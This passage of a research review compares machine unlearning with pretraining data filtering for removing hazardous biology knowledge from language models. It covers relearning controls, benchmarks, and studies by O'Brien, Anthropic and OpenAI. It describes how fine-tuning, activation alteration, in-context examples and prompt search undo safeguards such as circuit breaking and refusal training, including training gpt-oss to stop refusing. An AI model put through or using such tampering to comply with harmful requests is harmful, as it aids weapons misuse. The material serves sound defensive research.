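The same must hold when the two procedures are swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other. *TOFU* warns that this condition is hard to verify afterwards. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition, which used image classifiers, called for more than 500 copies of a model to estimate the spread of outcomes. Doing this for a large language model would take too much compute.

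### Exact and approximate unlearning

The retraining standard comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. Researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data too, though Bogen and colleagues say this reading is still disputed. Deleting a whole model because one person asked would be extreme, and retraining after every request would be very expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to reach the model that retraining would have produced.

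The standard suits requests to remove particular records, because the retrained model is what the company would have had if it had never used them. A request to remove dangerous knowledge is different, because the developer cares about what the model knows and can do, regardless of which documents it learned that from.

Retraining from scratch is the simplest exact unlearning method. Another is to split the data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. If one person's records are all in one of ten shards, the developer only has to retrain one of the ten models. The developer must choose this design before training, so it cannot help with a model that was trained another way. It also saves little retraining when the unwanted data is in every shard, as texts about virology probably would be.

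Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU are approximate in a looser sense, since no proof limits how much the resulting language model can differ from a retrained one. Researchers therefore have to compare it with a retrained model or a substitute for one. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as output suppression and suggest that these methods have more in common with alignment training than with unlearning.

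### Relearning with a proper control

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, including 5,000 airplanes. Their forget set was 500 atypical airplanes, which a model is unlikely to recognise from the other images. They trained a model of about 11 million parameters on the full dataset and applied various unlearning methods to it. They also trained a model from scratch on the 49,500 images outside the forget set.

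The retrained model correctly labelled just under half of the atypical airplanes. Guessing would score 10%, but the model did better because the 4,500 airplanes still in its training data helped it recognise some of the atypical ones. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling (which trains the model on random labels for the images to be forgotten), also brought accuracy down to around 50%, so by this measure they worked.

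Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100% in the models unlearned with those three methods, but stayed at about 50% in the retrained model.

The retrained model was also fine-tuned on the 4,500 airplanes, but it did not improve. This rules out the explanation that the unlearned models improved only because the fine-tuning made them better at recognising airplanes in general, including strange ones. The forgotten images must therefore have left something in the unlearned models' weights that the fine-tuning brought back.

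The control also explains the 50%. Without it, a researcher might take that score as a sign of incomplete unlearning and continue until accuracy fell to 10%. The model would then be worse at recognising unusual airplanes than one that had never seen them.

Siddiqui and colleagues extend the comparison to attackers who have some of the forgotten examples. Let R be the retain set, F₁ the forgotten examples that the attacker has, and A′ the fine-tuning procedure. Unlearning resists the attack if, on the rest of the forget set,

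accuracy of A′(unlearned model, R and F₁) ≤ accuracy of A′(retrained model, R and F₁)

When the fine-tuning data included 100 of the forgotten airplane examples, the retrained model's accuracy on the rest rose slightly. An unlearned model could gain that much by learning from scratch, so only a larger rise counts against the unlearning method.

The contrast between the retrained model and the unlearned models depended on using atypical images. When the forget set contained typical or randomly chosen airplanes, the retrained model classified almost all of them correctly before any fine-tuning, and the contrast mostly disappeared. A relearning test is therefore of little use for material that a model would get right without training on it.

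The contrast held for atypical images from all ten classes, where the retrained model's accuracy stayed very low. It was smaller on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. After fine-tuning on the retain set, the SCRUB model scored 93.4% on the forgotten images and the retrained model 63.5%. (The retrained model's score is from the table; the text gives it as close to 50%.) The SCRUB model already scored higher before fine-tuning, at 85.7% compared with 67.5%.

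An unlearned model can also match a retrained one on one test and fail another. Siddiqui and colleagues ran a simple membership inference test, which tries to tell from a model's loss whether an image was in its training data. The test was right 52.2% of the time for the retrained model and 51.6% for the model unlearned with SCRUB, compared with 50% for guessing. By this test, SCRUB left no more trace of the forgotten images than retraining did, but fine-tuning brought them back almost completely. A more elaborate membership test might have detected the difference.

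These image classifiers are tiny compared with a language model, where unlearned knowledge may return in a different way. For example, earlier work found that storing a language model's weights with less precision can bring back unlearned knowledge, but this did not happen in the classifiers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much biology an unlearned language model would recover, though the design of the experiment applies to language models much better.

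### Which benchmarks include a reference model

Repeating this experiment with pretrained knowledge would mean pretraining a language model twice, which few unlearning researchers can afford. Even those who could would have to decide what to leave out. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that no clear line separates the biology needed for a weapon from the biology a model should keep, and that nobody can find every training document from which a model learned the former.

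TOFU and MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, avoid both problems because models learn the target knowledge through fine-tuning. Researchers only have to repeat the fine-tuning, and they know exactly which texts it used. WMDP tests what models learned in pretraining, so it has no retrained model to compare against.

| Benchmark | Source of the knowledge | Forget set | Retain set | Reference model |
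|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fine-tuning | Questions and answers about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | The same for the other authors | Fine-tuned on the retain set only |
| MUSE | Fine-tuning | BBC news articles, or the *Harry Potter* books | Other BBC articles, or a *Harry Potter* fan wiki | Fine-tuned on the retain set only |
| WMDP | Pretraining | Biology papers and GitHub pages | Texts on neighbouring subjects, or Wikipedia articles | None |

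*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU compares an unlearned model with the reference by means of a truth ratio, calculated for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) / P(right answer, reworded)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and the exponent corrects for the answer's length in tokens. If the corrected probabilities are 0.2 for the wrong answers and 0.6 for the right one, the ratio is 0.33, which suggests that the model has learned the fact. A model that has not learned it should give a ratio nearer 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' ratios by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forgetting score, and a low score means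 that the test detects a difference between the models.

For Llama-2-7B, none of TOFU's four original methods scored above 0.01 when the task was to forget two authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported 0.99 out of 1 for its own method. That is a large improvement, but a difference is easiest to miss on this task, the smallest, because it has only 40 questions. With 40 ratios from each model, the cumulative distributions can be about 30 percentage points apart before the test rejects a match at the 5% level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

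In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real texts. For the news task, they started from Llama-2-7B, which came out before the BBC articles they used. They fine-tuned one copy on both the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set alone, then unlearned the forget set from the first. In one test, they gave the model the start of a forgotten article and compared its continuation with the original. In others, they asked it questions about the forgotten and retained articles. They scored the overlap in wording from 0 to 100.

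| Model | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both sets | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The reference model scored well above zero on articles it had never seen, presumably because common words overlap and some answers are easy to guess. The zeros for gradient ascent and plain NPO therefore indicate damage, as their zeros on retained articles confirm. NPO with a retain term erred in both directions. It mostly stopped quoting the forgotten articles, and was far worse than the reference at continuing them, but it kept many of the facts and answered questions about the articles much better than the reference did.

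Lee and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell which articles a model had unlearned. They calculated the chance that a random forgotten article has a higher loss than a random unseen one. The chance was 47% for the reference model, close to the 50% expected if nothing distinguishes the two groups. It was about 97% for NPO with a retain term, because unlearning had made the loss on forgotten articles abnormally high. An outsider could use this to identify the articles as reliably as if their loss were abnormally low.

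For WMDP, Li and colleagues applied their unlearning methods to models that other organisations had pretrained, so they could compare each model only with its earlier version and with the 25% score expected from guessing. MUSE's results suggest that 25% may be the wrong target for some questions, since a model trained without the hazardous texts could still answer them using ordinary biology.

A model retrained without WMDP's forget set could still learn the hazardous facts from textbooks, reviews and web pages, because the set is only a sample of papers on the subject. A useful reference model would have to be trained without any documents that teach the hazardous material.

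### Filtered models as approximate retrained models

Data filtering aims to remove exactly the documents whose content unlearning is meant to erase, so a model pretrained on filtered data approximates a model retrained without them, provided that the rest of its training matches the unfiltered model's. Filtering is therefore an alternative to unlearning, and the filtered model is also the best available standard for judging whether unlearning has removed the knowledge.

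Hu and colleagues could also have trained a filtered version of their model on the background text as a control. If the filtered model's WMDP score had stayed near 25%, nearly all of the unlearned model's 23-point gain would have been recovery, but if it had reached 35%, about ten points could have been new learning. The same control would improve the tests by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger.

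But a filter doesn't catch exactly the right documents. Let H be all the documents that teach the hazardous knowledge and C the ones the filter catches. The ideal reference is A(D \ H), whereas filtering produces A(D \ C).

If the filter misses hazardous documents, the filtered model learns some of the knowledge that the reference should lack. An unlearned model could then match the filtered model while keeping some of that knowledge. Fine-tuning might also restore what the filtered model learned from the missed documents, which would make an unlearned model's recovery look less serious than it was.

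Removing harmless documents causes the opposite error. The filtered model then has less knowledge of ordinary biology than the ideal reference, so it may fail hazardous questions that the reference could answer by inference. An unlearned model that had lost only the hazardous knowledge would score higher than the filtered model, and its unlearning would seem incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, so this error is worth checking for in their experiment, and scores on neighbouring subjects can help to detect it.

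Training is also partly random, so a filtered model is only one of many that the same procedure could have produced. Small differences between an unlearned and a filtered model may therefore be due to chance. A jump of 30 or 40 points in one but not the other would be much harder to explain that way.

If a filter worked perfectly, unlearning could at best remove knowledge equally well. A developer would need some other reason to prefer unlearning, such as being able to use it on a finished model.

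### Removed data and remaining abilities

Bogen and colleagues object to treating retraining as a "gold standard". They argue that removing data does not guarantee that a model can't produce similar content, because generative models combine what they learned from the remaining data. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still write that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. In their chemistry example, formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from what schools teach, and removing all school chemistry from the training data would severely weaken the model.

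They illustrate the objection with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training images include people's own photographs of him. This makes the case closer to incomplete filtering, and weaker than the other two examples as evidence that models can reconstruct missing material. It does show how hard it is to decide what to remove.

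The objection is correct that removing data does not guarantee protection. In the image classifier experiments, the retrained model recognised typical airplanes that were missing from its training data, but fewer than half of the atypical ones. The protection depends on how much of the dangerous knowledge a model could infer from the rest of its training data, which will vary between subjects. For example, an isolated experimental result is harder to infer than a simple chemical formula.

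Users can also supply the removed information in a prompt. Bogen and colleagues note that a model may then reason about it, and may even give the same answer as before. A retrained model would do the same, so matching one does not prevent this. Circuit breaking worked better than data filtering when the information was supplied. It moves a model away from the formal standard of a retrained model, but may be just what a developer wants.

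The retrained model is therefore a standard for what a model knows, but a model's behaviour needs separate tests. To test knowledge, researchers can give an unlearned model and a model trained on filtered data the same fine-tuning, then compare their scores on the forget topic. To test behaviour, they can ask for harmful content directly, disguise the request, or put the missing documents in the prompt.

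## Filtering against circuit breaking in 6.9-billion-parameter models

"Deep Ignorance", an August 2025 preprint by O'Brien and colleagues that later appeared at ICLR 2026, compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a comparison that most unlearning studies lack. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered text, applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered one, and gave them all the same tests. Filtering remained far more effective than circuit breaking when they trained the models further. Circuit breaking did better on several of the other tests, and it helped most when the prompt contained the information that filtering had removed.

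### A blocklist and a classifier

The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers from Li and colleagues' biology forget set and pick out terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped any term that had more than 60% of its occurrences in general biology papers.

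A document that contains two or more of the terms goes to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers used another model to rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, to help the classifier recognise the same material in other forms. Searching for terms takes very little computing, and more than 90% of documents never reach the classifier.

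On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents on the target topic. It also flagged a lot of harmless text, and only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that topic. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it caught. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the shorter second stage of training. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the second stage, where it removed 4.96%. Documents that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared replaced those the weak filter removed in the second stage, to keep the amount of science there about the same.

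The classifier also removed some documents by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of what it removed, which includes a news report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They set the classifier to remove a document if any part of it scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data, because that would have required labelling a large amount of it, but they consider better accuracy an achievable engineering task.

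The entire two-stage filter, applied throughout training, took 0.83% of training compute, including the compute for the large models that prepared the terms and examples. Running the classifier over the documents took less than a third of that 0.83%. The weak filter took 0.61% because it skipped the classifier in pretraining.

### The models and the rival defence

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models trained on a little of it twice to reach the same total. O'Brien and colleagues trained only long enough to get the unfiltered model past 50% on the WMDP biology questions. It scored 52.8%, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model of similar size. They also left out the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

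Circuit breaking, like RMU, trains a finished model on a forget set and a retain set and computes its loss from the activations. Let h₀(t) be the original model's activations on a token t at some layer, and h(t) the activations of the model in training. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ × ‖h₀‖)

The cosine between two lists of numbers is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Circuit breaking pushes the cosine between the original and new activations towards 0 on forget-set tokens, while keeping the activations on retain-set tokens close to where they were. If each token had only two activations, a forget-set token that started at (3, 4) could end at (−4, 3) or (8, −6), both at right angles to the original. RMU instead moves the activations of every forget-set token towards one fixed target. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit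 breaking at six of the model's 32 layers by training small sets of added weights.

A second version combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which simulates attacks during training. At each step, a search alters the model's activations to draw out the unwanted answers, and the model then learns to withhold them despite the alteration.

They chose these methods because earlier benchmarking had found circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant post-training defence, and other work had found that latent adversarial training could slightly strengthen such defences. They rejected TAR because it required a lot of compute, and because other researchers had found that it damaged the model's fluency and that fine-tuning could still undo its protection.

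### Repairing the multiple-choice test

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. To find the questions with this kind of flaw, O'Brien and colleagues showed three large models the four answer choices for each of the 1,273 questions, but not the question. The models scored 50%, 51% and 55%. All three picked the right answer on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed at random independently.

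Dropping those 405 guessable questions left a harder set of 868. The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on the guessable questions and 43.2% on the rest. Even the model with the strong filter scored 49.1% on the guessable questions and 39.9% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark score would suggest that it had kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing.

The harder set still contains some clues to the right answers. If the three large models were right on 405 questions that were later dropped, their overall scores imply that they also picked the right answer for 27% to 34% of the remaining questions without seeing the question text. A score in the low thirties on this set is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

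The other repair was to take the answer choices out of the prompt. The model sees only the question, and the testers score the text of each answer separately:

score = (1/n) × sum of log p over the answer's n tokens

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token, given the question and the answer so far. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps the score from favouring short answers, since each extra token lowers the total probability. Shone and Dunlap used a similar measure on unlearned models. Removing 197 questions that depend on seeing the choices, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, left 1,076. This test is harder for every model because none can compare the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3% on it, compared with 64.6% on the harder multiple-choice set.

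Filtering might also have lowered the multiple-choice scores by removing exercises in that format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions, excluding any with blocked terms. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten, so a lack of training on the format does not explain the gap.

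### Scores before any attack

The table gives the percentage results for every combination of the two filters. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in second stage | Harder multiple choice | Answer text | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
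| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different multiple-choice scores for the first three models.)

All four filtered models scored at chance on the answer-text test, where random guessing would score within about 2.6 points of 25% 95% of the time. In the multiple-choice format, they lost only about half, or slightly less, of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from test-taking skill, since it disappeared when the models couldn't compare the options.

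The four filtered models score close to one another and well below the unfiltered model on both tests, so the gap is unlikely to be a fluke. However, models with the same pretraining filter probably share a pretraining run, which would make their results less independent.

The filters did little harm to general abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. With the weak filter, the average across four general tests rose, but almost all of the increase came from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so this is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. O'Brien and colleagues limit their claim of no net loss to abilities outside biology, but a filter this broad would probably do the most damage to knowledge of harmless biology.

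Circuit breaking also did little harm to general abilities. It beat filtering on the multiple-choice questions but did worse on the answer-text test. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's handling of text on the hazardous topic, so the model may also be unable to spot a suspiciously long answer, while a filtered model can read the question normally and make an educated guess. The multiple-choice result therefore does not necessarily mean that circuit breaking left the model with less knowledge than filtering did.

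### Prompts and altered activations

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to elicit the knowledge without changing the weights. In the simplest test, which any user could run, they put other questions from the benchmark, with their answers, in the prompt. Filtering lowered scores relative to the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered them more. In another test, they used an automated search to find text that would make a model answer correctly when placed before any question. This search requires access to the model's output probabilities. Filtering was a better defense against it, on average, than circuit breaking.

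The third test altered the model's internal activations, which requires access to the weights. The testers searched for a single alteration that would improve the answers to a group of questions. Filtering resisted the attack better on the answer-text test, but on multiple choice the attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the alteration gave the models a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. That seems likely, because the gain did not carry over to the answer-text test, and one alteration applied to every question could hardly contain the facts needed to answer each of them.

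### Further training on hazardous and harmless text

Filtering showed its clearest advantage when researchers trained the models further on Li and colleagues' biology forget set. They trained each model for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and averaged the results of four runs. This is a hard test for a defence because the forget set includes the papers the WMDP questions are based on. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the circuit-broken models, which lost their protection early.

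Each run here used about 160,000 passages of text, counting repeats. In the earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues found on models of at least a billion parameters, no test used more than 64,000. Łucki and colleagues used at most 3,000.

An attacker might instead try to restore the knowledge with the documents the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one, using the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier rated most hazardous. The same amount of text from the forget set raised WMDP scores more, especially on the answer-text test, so the main test had used unusually effective material. The researchers expect the difference to shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed, since 80,000 documents are a small part of it.

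They also trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous topic. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their WMDP scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The circuit-broken models must still have contained the knowledge, because the filtered models, which stand in here for retrained ones, gained nothing from the same text. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same contrast in image classifiers.

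The result also matters for harmless uses, because a company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own documents could remove the protection without noticing.

### How large was the retraining test?

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but it was a tiny amount of training compared with what produced the model. A common estimate of the computation in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

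For each parameter and token, the network needs about two operations to make its predictions and four to work out how the weights should change. The two amounts are then

pretraining: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

retraining test: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹

The test used about 0.06% as much computation as pretraining. The share is 0.04% using O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of 3.14 × 10²² operations for pretraining, which includes calculations their software repeated to save memory.

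They acknowledge that anyone with the equipment and skill to train a model for 100 steps could run it for thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, so they infer that collecting suitable text might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and more for truly dangerous material. This estimate is loose, because the $200,000 also paid for writing the questions and the papers in the forget set were already public. They also acknowledge that nobody knows much about how the effort of assembling such text relates to its effect on a model.

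In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The experiments support a weaker claim, that further training on a limited amount of text from a particular set of papers did not close the gap with the unfiltered model. According to the paper, its attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover. O'Brien later wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he could have made the risks clearer.

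The unfiltered model also had little specialist knowledge. It scored only 11 points above chance on the answer-text test, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 21 points above. A stronger model might work out more of the missing facts from the text left after filtering, or learn faster from a few papers, and these experiments can't rule out either possibility.

### Information in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still read them in its prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the forget set. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, that other people would find hard, and that anyone could answer by reading the abstract. They then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt.

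When the prompt included the abstract, which contained the answer, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking did not do well, because circuit breaking responds to the topic of the text, wherever the text comes from.

This weakness matters more as developers connect models to search tools, because the model can then fetch the abstract itself. But the questions only required the model to find an answer in one short, preselected passage. Planning a dangerous project would involve finding many documents, judging which to trust and filling the gaps between them. A model without the background knowledge might do this badly, but the experiment did not test that.

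None of the defences worked when the testers first trained a model on the forget set and then gave it the abstract. Apparently, the further training undoes circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies the facts that filtering left out.

### Combining filtering with other training

Filtering and circuit breaking together often worked better against any one attack than either did alone. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models became more resistant to example questions in the prompt and to altered activations, the tests in which filtering had done worse. Scores on the other tests were similar, with perhaps a slight gain in resistance to further training.

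O'Brien and colleagues had less success with false information. Roger had suggested that mixing false facts with true ones might make the true ones unrecoverable, and they hoped this would strengthen a filtered model. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the specialist content with garbled school biology. They added these texts to the second stage of training for models with the strong filter.

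The false texts slowed recovery a little on multiple-choice questions, but they did not help on the other measures and often made the scores worse. A model can't learn true facts from false ones, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting clues in the answers. They also blame the method, because rewriting each paper separately produced thousands of unrelated errors rather than one coherent false account. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this way of producing false texts than against training on false texts in general.

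### Facts and behaviour

Filtering appears to work less well when the unwanted behaviour doesn't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models trained by other researchers, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. A grading model scored, from 0 to 1, how fully each complied with harmful requests.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
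|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers (two methods) | 0.55 and 0.54 | 0.56 and 0.57 |

Filtering stopped the model from complying with plain requests, but it made the model easier to mislead with examples and gave no protection against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a few examples can teach a model to be rude or obliging because such behavior requires no precise information, whereas a specialist fact comes from a small number of documents and is hard to reconstruct without them. The evidence comes from a single pair of small models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a developer who filters out dangerous biology still needs another way to make the model refuse harmful requests that depend only on common knowledge.

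### From circuit breaking to RMU and refusal training

The paper compared filtering with neither RMU nor plain refusal training, so what it implies for them has to rest partly on other experiments.

There is a strong case that filtering would withstand further training better than RMU. RMU and circuit breaking both disrupt the activations on a topic while leaving the rest of the model nearly unchanged, and training on harmless text can undo both. In earlier tests, training on ten examples of general biology or a set of school mathematics problems restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. It would be surprising if RMU lasted longer than circuit breaking, which benchmarking had ranked as the most tamper-resistant method. But the earlier tests used different models and less training, so they don't show how much sooner RMU would fail than filtering.

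RMU's performance in the other tests is harder to predict. Like circuit breaking, it reacts to the topic of the text, so it might also stop a model from using an abstract in the prompt, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this. The result applies least well to NPO, which lowers the probability of particular answers rather than scrambling activations. Łucki and colleagues found NPO harder to reverse than RMU, though training on a thousand harmless examples still restored the full biology score.

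Refusal training would have made little sense in this experiment, because the models weren't chat assistants and the tests compared probabilities instead of grading replies. It leaves the knowledge in the weights by design, and in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, training on ten examples restored 80% of the accuracy it had removed. In the blog post on their work, O'Brien and colleagues call refusal training and input filters fragile and consider them plausible only when the developer controls and monitors all access to the model, a setting they did not test. On a company's own servers, where users can't train the model, refusal training might work as well as circuit breaking at blocking questions about a supplied document, unless the user finds a jailbreak. Filtering's large advantage in these experiments is against people who can change the weights.

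## Other filtering experiments and what developers have done

The filters O'Brien and colleagues tested all start from one list of blocked terms, so their results alone would be thin evidence for filtering. Anthropic and OpenAI also published results in August 2025. Anthropic found that filtering worked, though with a smaller effect. OpenAI saw little or no effect, but its comparison had much weaker controls.

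### Anthropic's filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to keep text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of Anthropic's pretraining data, and compared six ways of finding it. The method that needed the least compute looked for names on a list, and another used pairs of neighbouring words. A third used a "canary" model specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The others used a language model to classify documents, either a small one fine-tuned on labelled examples or Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written rules.

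They had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions from MMLU, and a version of it without refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The Sonnet classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.) Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the small model.

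Chen and colleagues also tried Sonnet as a second filtering step after the small model. A model pretrained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had scored highest. A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its score on synthetic documents alone. Adding the list of names didn't consistently help either, and they chose to use the small model by itself.

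To measure the effect, they pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. Both had the same number of training examples, because the filtered set came from a larger pool. They scored each filtered model by how much of its partner's lead over guessing it kept:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

When the classifier's threshold for dropping a document was 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing therefore fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter achieved a 46% reduction on the full set of WMDP biology questions.

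An overly aggressive filter was most likely to harm performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. At the chosen threshold of 0.939, the filtered model showed no significant loss on these subjects, or on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU as a whole, although the mathematics scores were noisy. Chen and colleagues plotted results for a range of thresholds. If they chose 0.939 after seeing the scores, the tradeoff probably looks a little better than it would on a new test.

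A bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge. It scored less than nine points above chance, and a model can gain more than that on the biology questions from the length of the answers alone. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized. The experiment shows that a different group with a different classifier could keep out a small amount of hazardous knowledge with little loss of other capabilities. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning the filtered model on hazardous text and supplying the missing information in a prompt for future work, so their result adds no evidence on tamper resistance.

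### OpenAI's comparison of two models

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker trained it further, and briefly discusses filtering.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model that does about as well as gpt-oss on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They trained it to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, but the two models reached similar biology scores, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

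The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Wallace and colleagues describe only one difference in the data, the halving. If o4-mini's data also went through the GPT-4o filters, the comparison can't show whether those filters had any effect.

Halving a dataset is also a much weaker measure than filtering out a topic. If a fact appears in forty documents, about twenty will remain, and a model may learn it from those. OpenAI says in its gpt-oss model card that it trained on trillions of tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion. Half the biology in OpenAI's dataset could easily be more than all the biology in theirs.

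The two models may also differ in size, design and training, and any of these differences could have made up for the missing biology data. Their similar GPQA scores don't rule this out, because GPQA includes biology questions. Choosing models with similar GPQA scores therefore makes it more likely that they will perform similarly on biology.

The tests may matter as well. WMDP mostly asks for facts, while OpenAI's biology evaluations include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and explaining why an experiment went wrong. A model that reasons well might do these things without having read the specialist papers. If so, filters would lose value as models get better at reasoning, which makes this the most worrying explanation for anyone relying on filtering. The published comparison can't separate it from the simpler explanations, but comparing two copies of gpt-oss, trained with and without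 the CBRN filters, could.

Wallace and colleagues point out that if halving the biology text made so little difference, an attacker may also gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it.

The same paper also describes an attack on refusal training. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace and colleagues used the model's weights to train it further, rewarding compliance. This brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% and kept the model's general ability. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. After more training on biology, and with access to a web browser, the model beat the human experts' score on the questions it had refused, but it still scored below them at debugging protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the paper's four biology tests, by a single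 point. There was no unfiltered gpt-oss to attack in the same way, so these results can't show whether the filters limited what the attacked model could do.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

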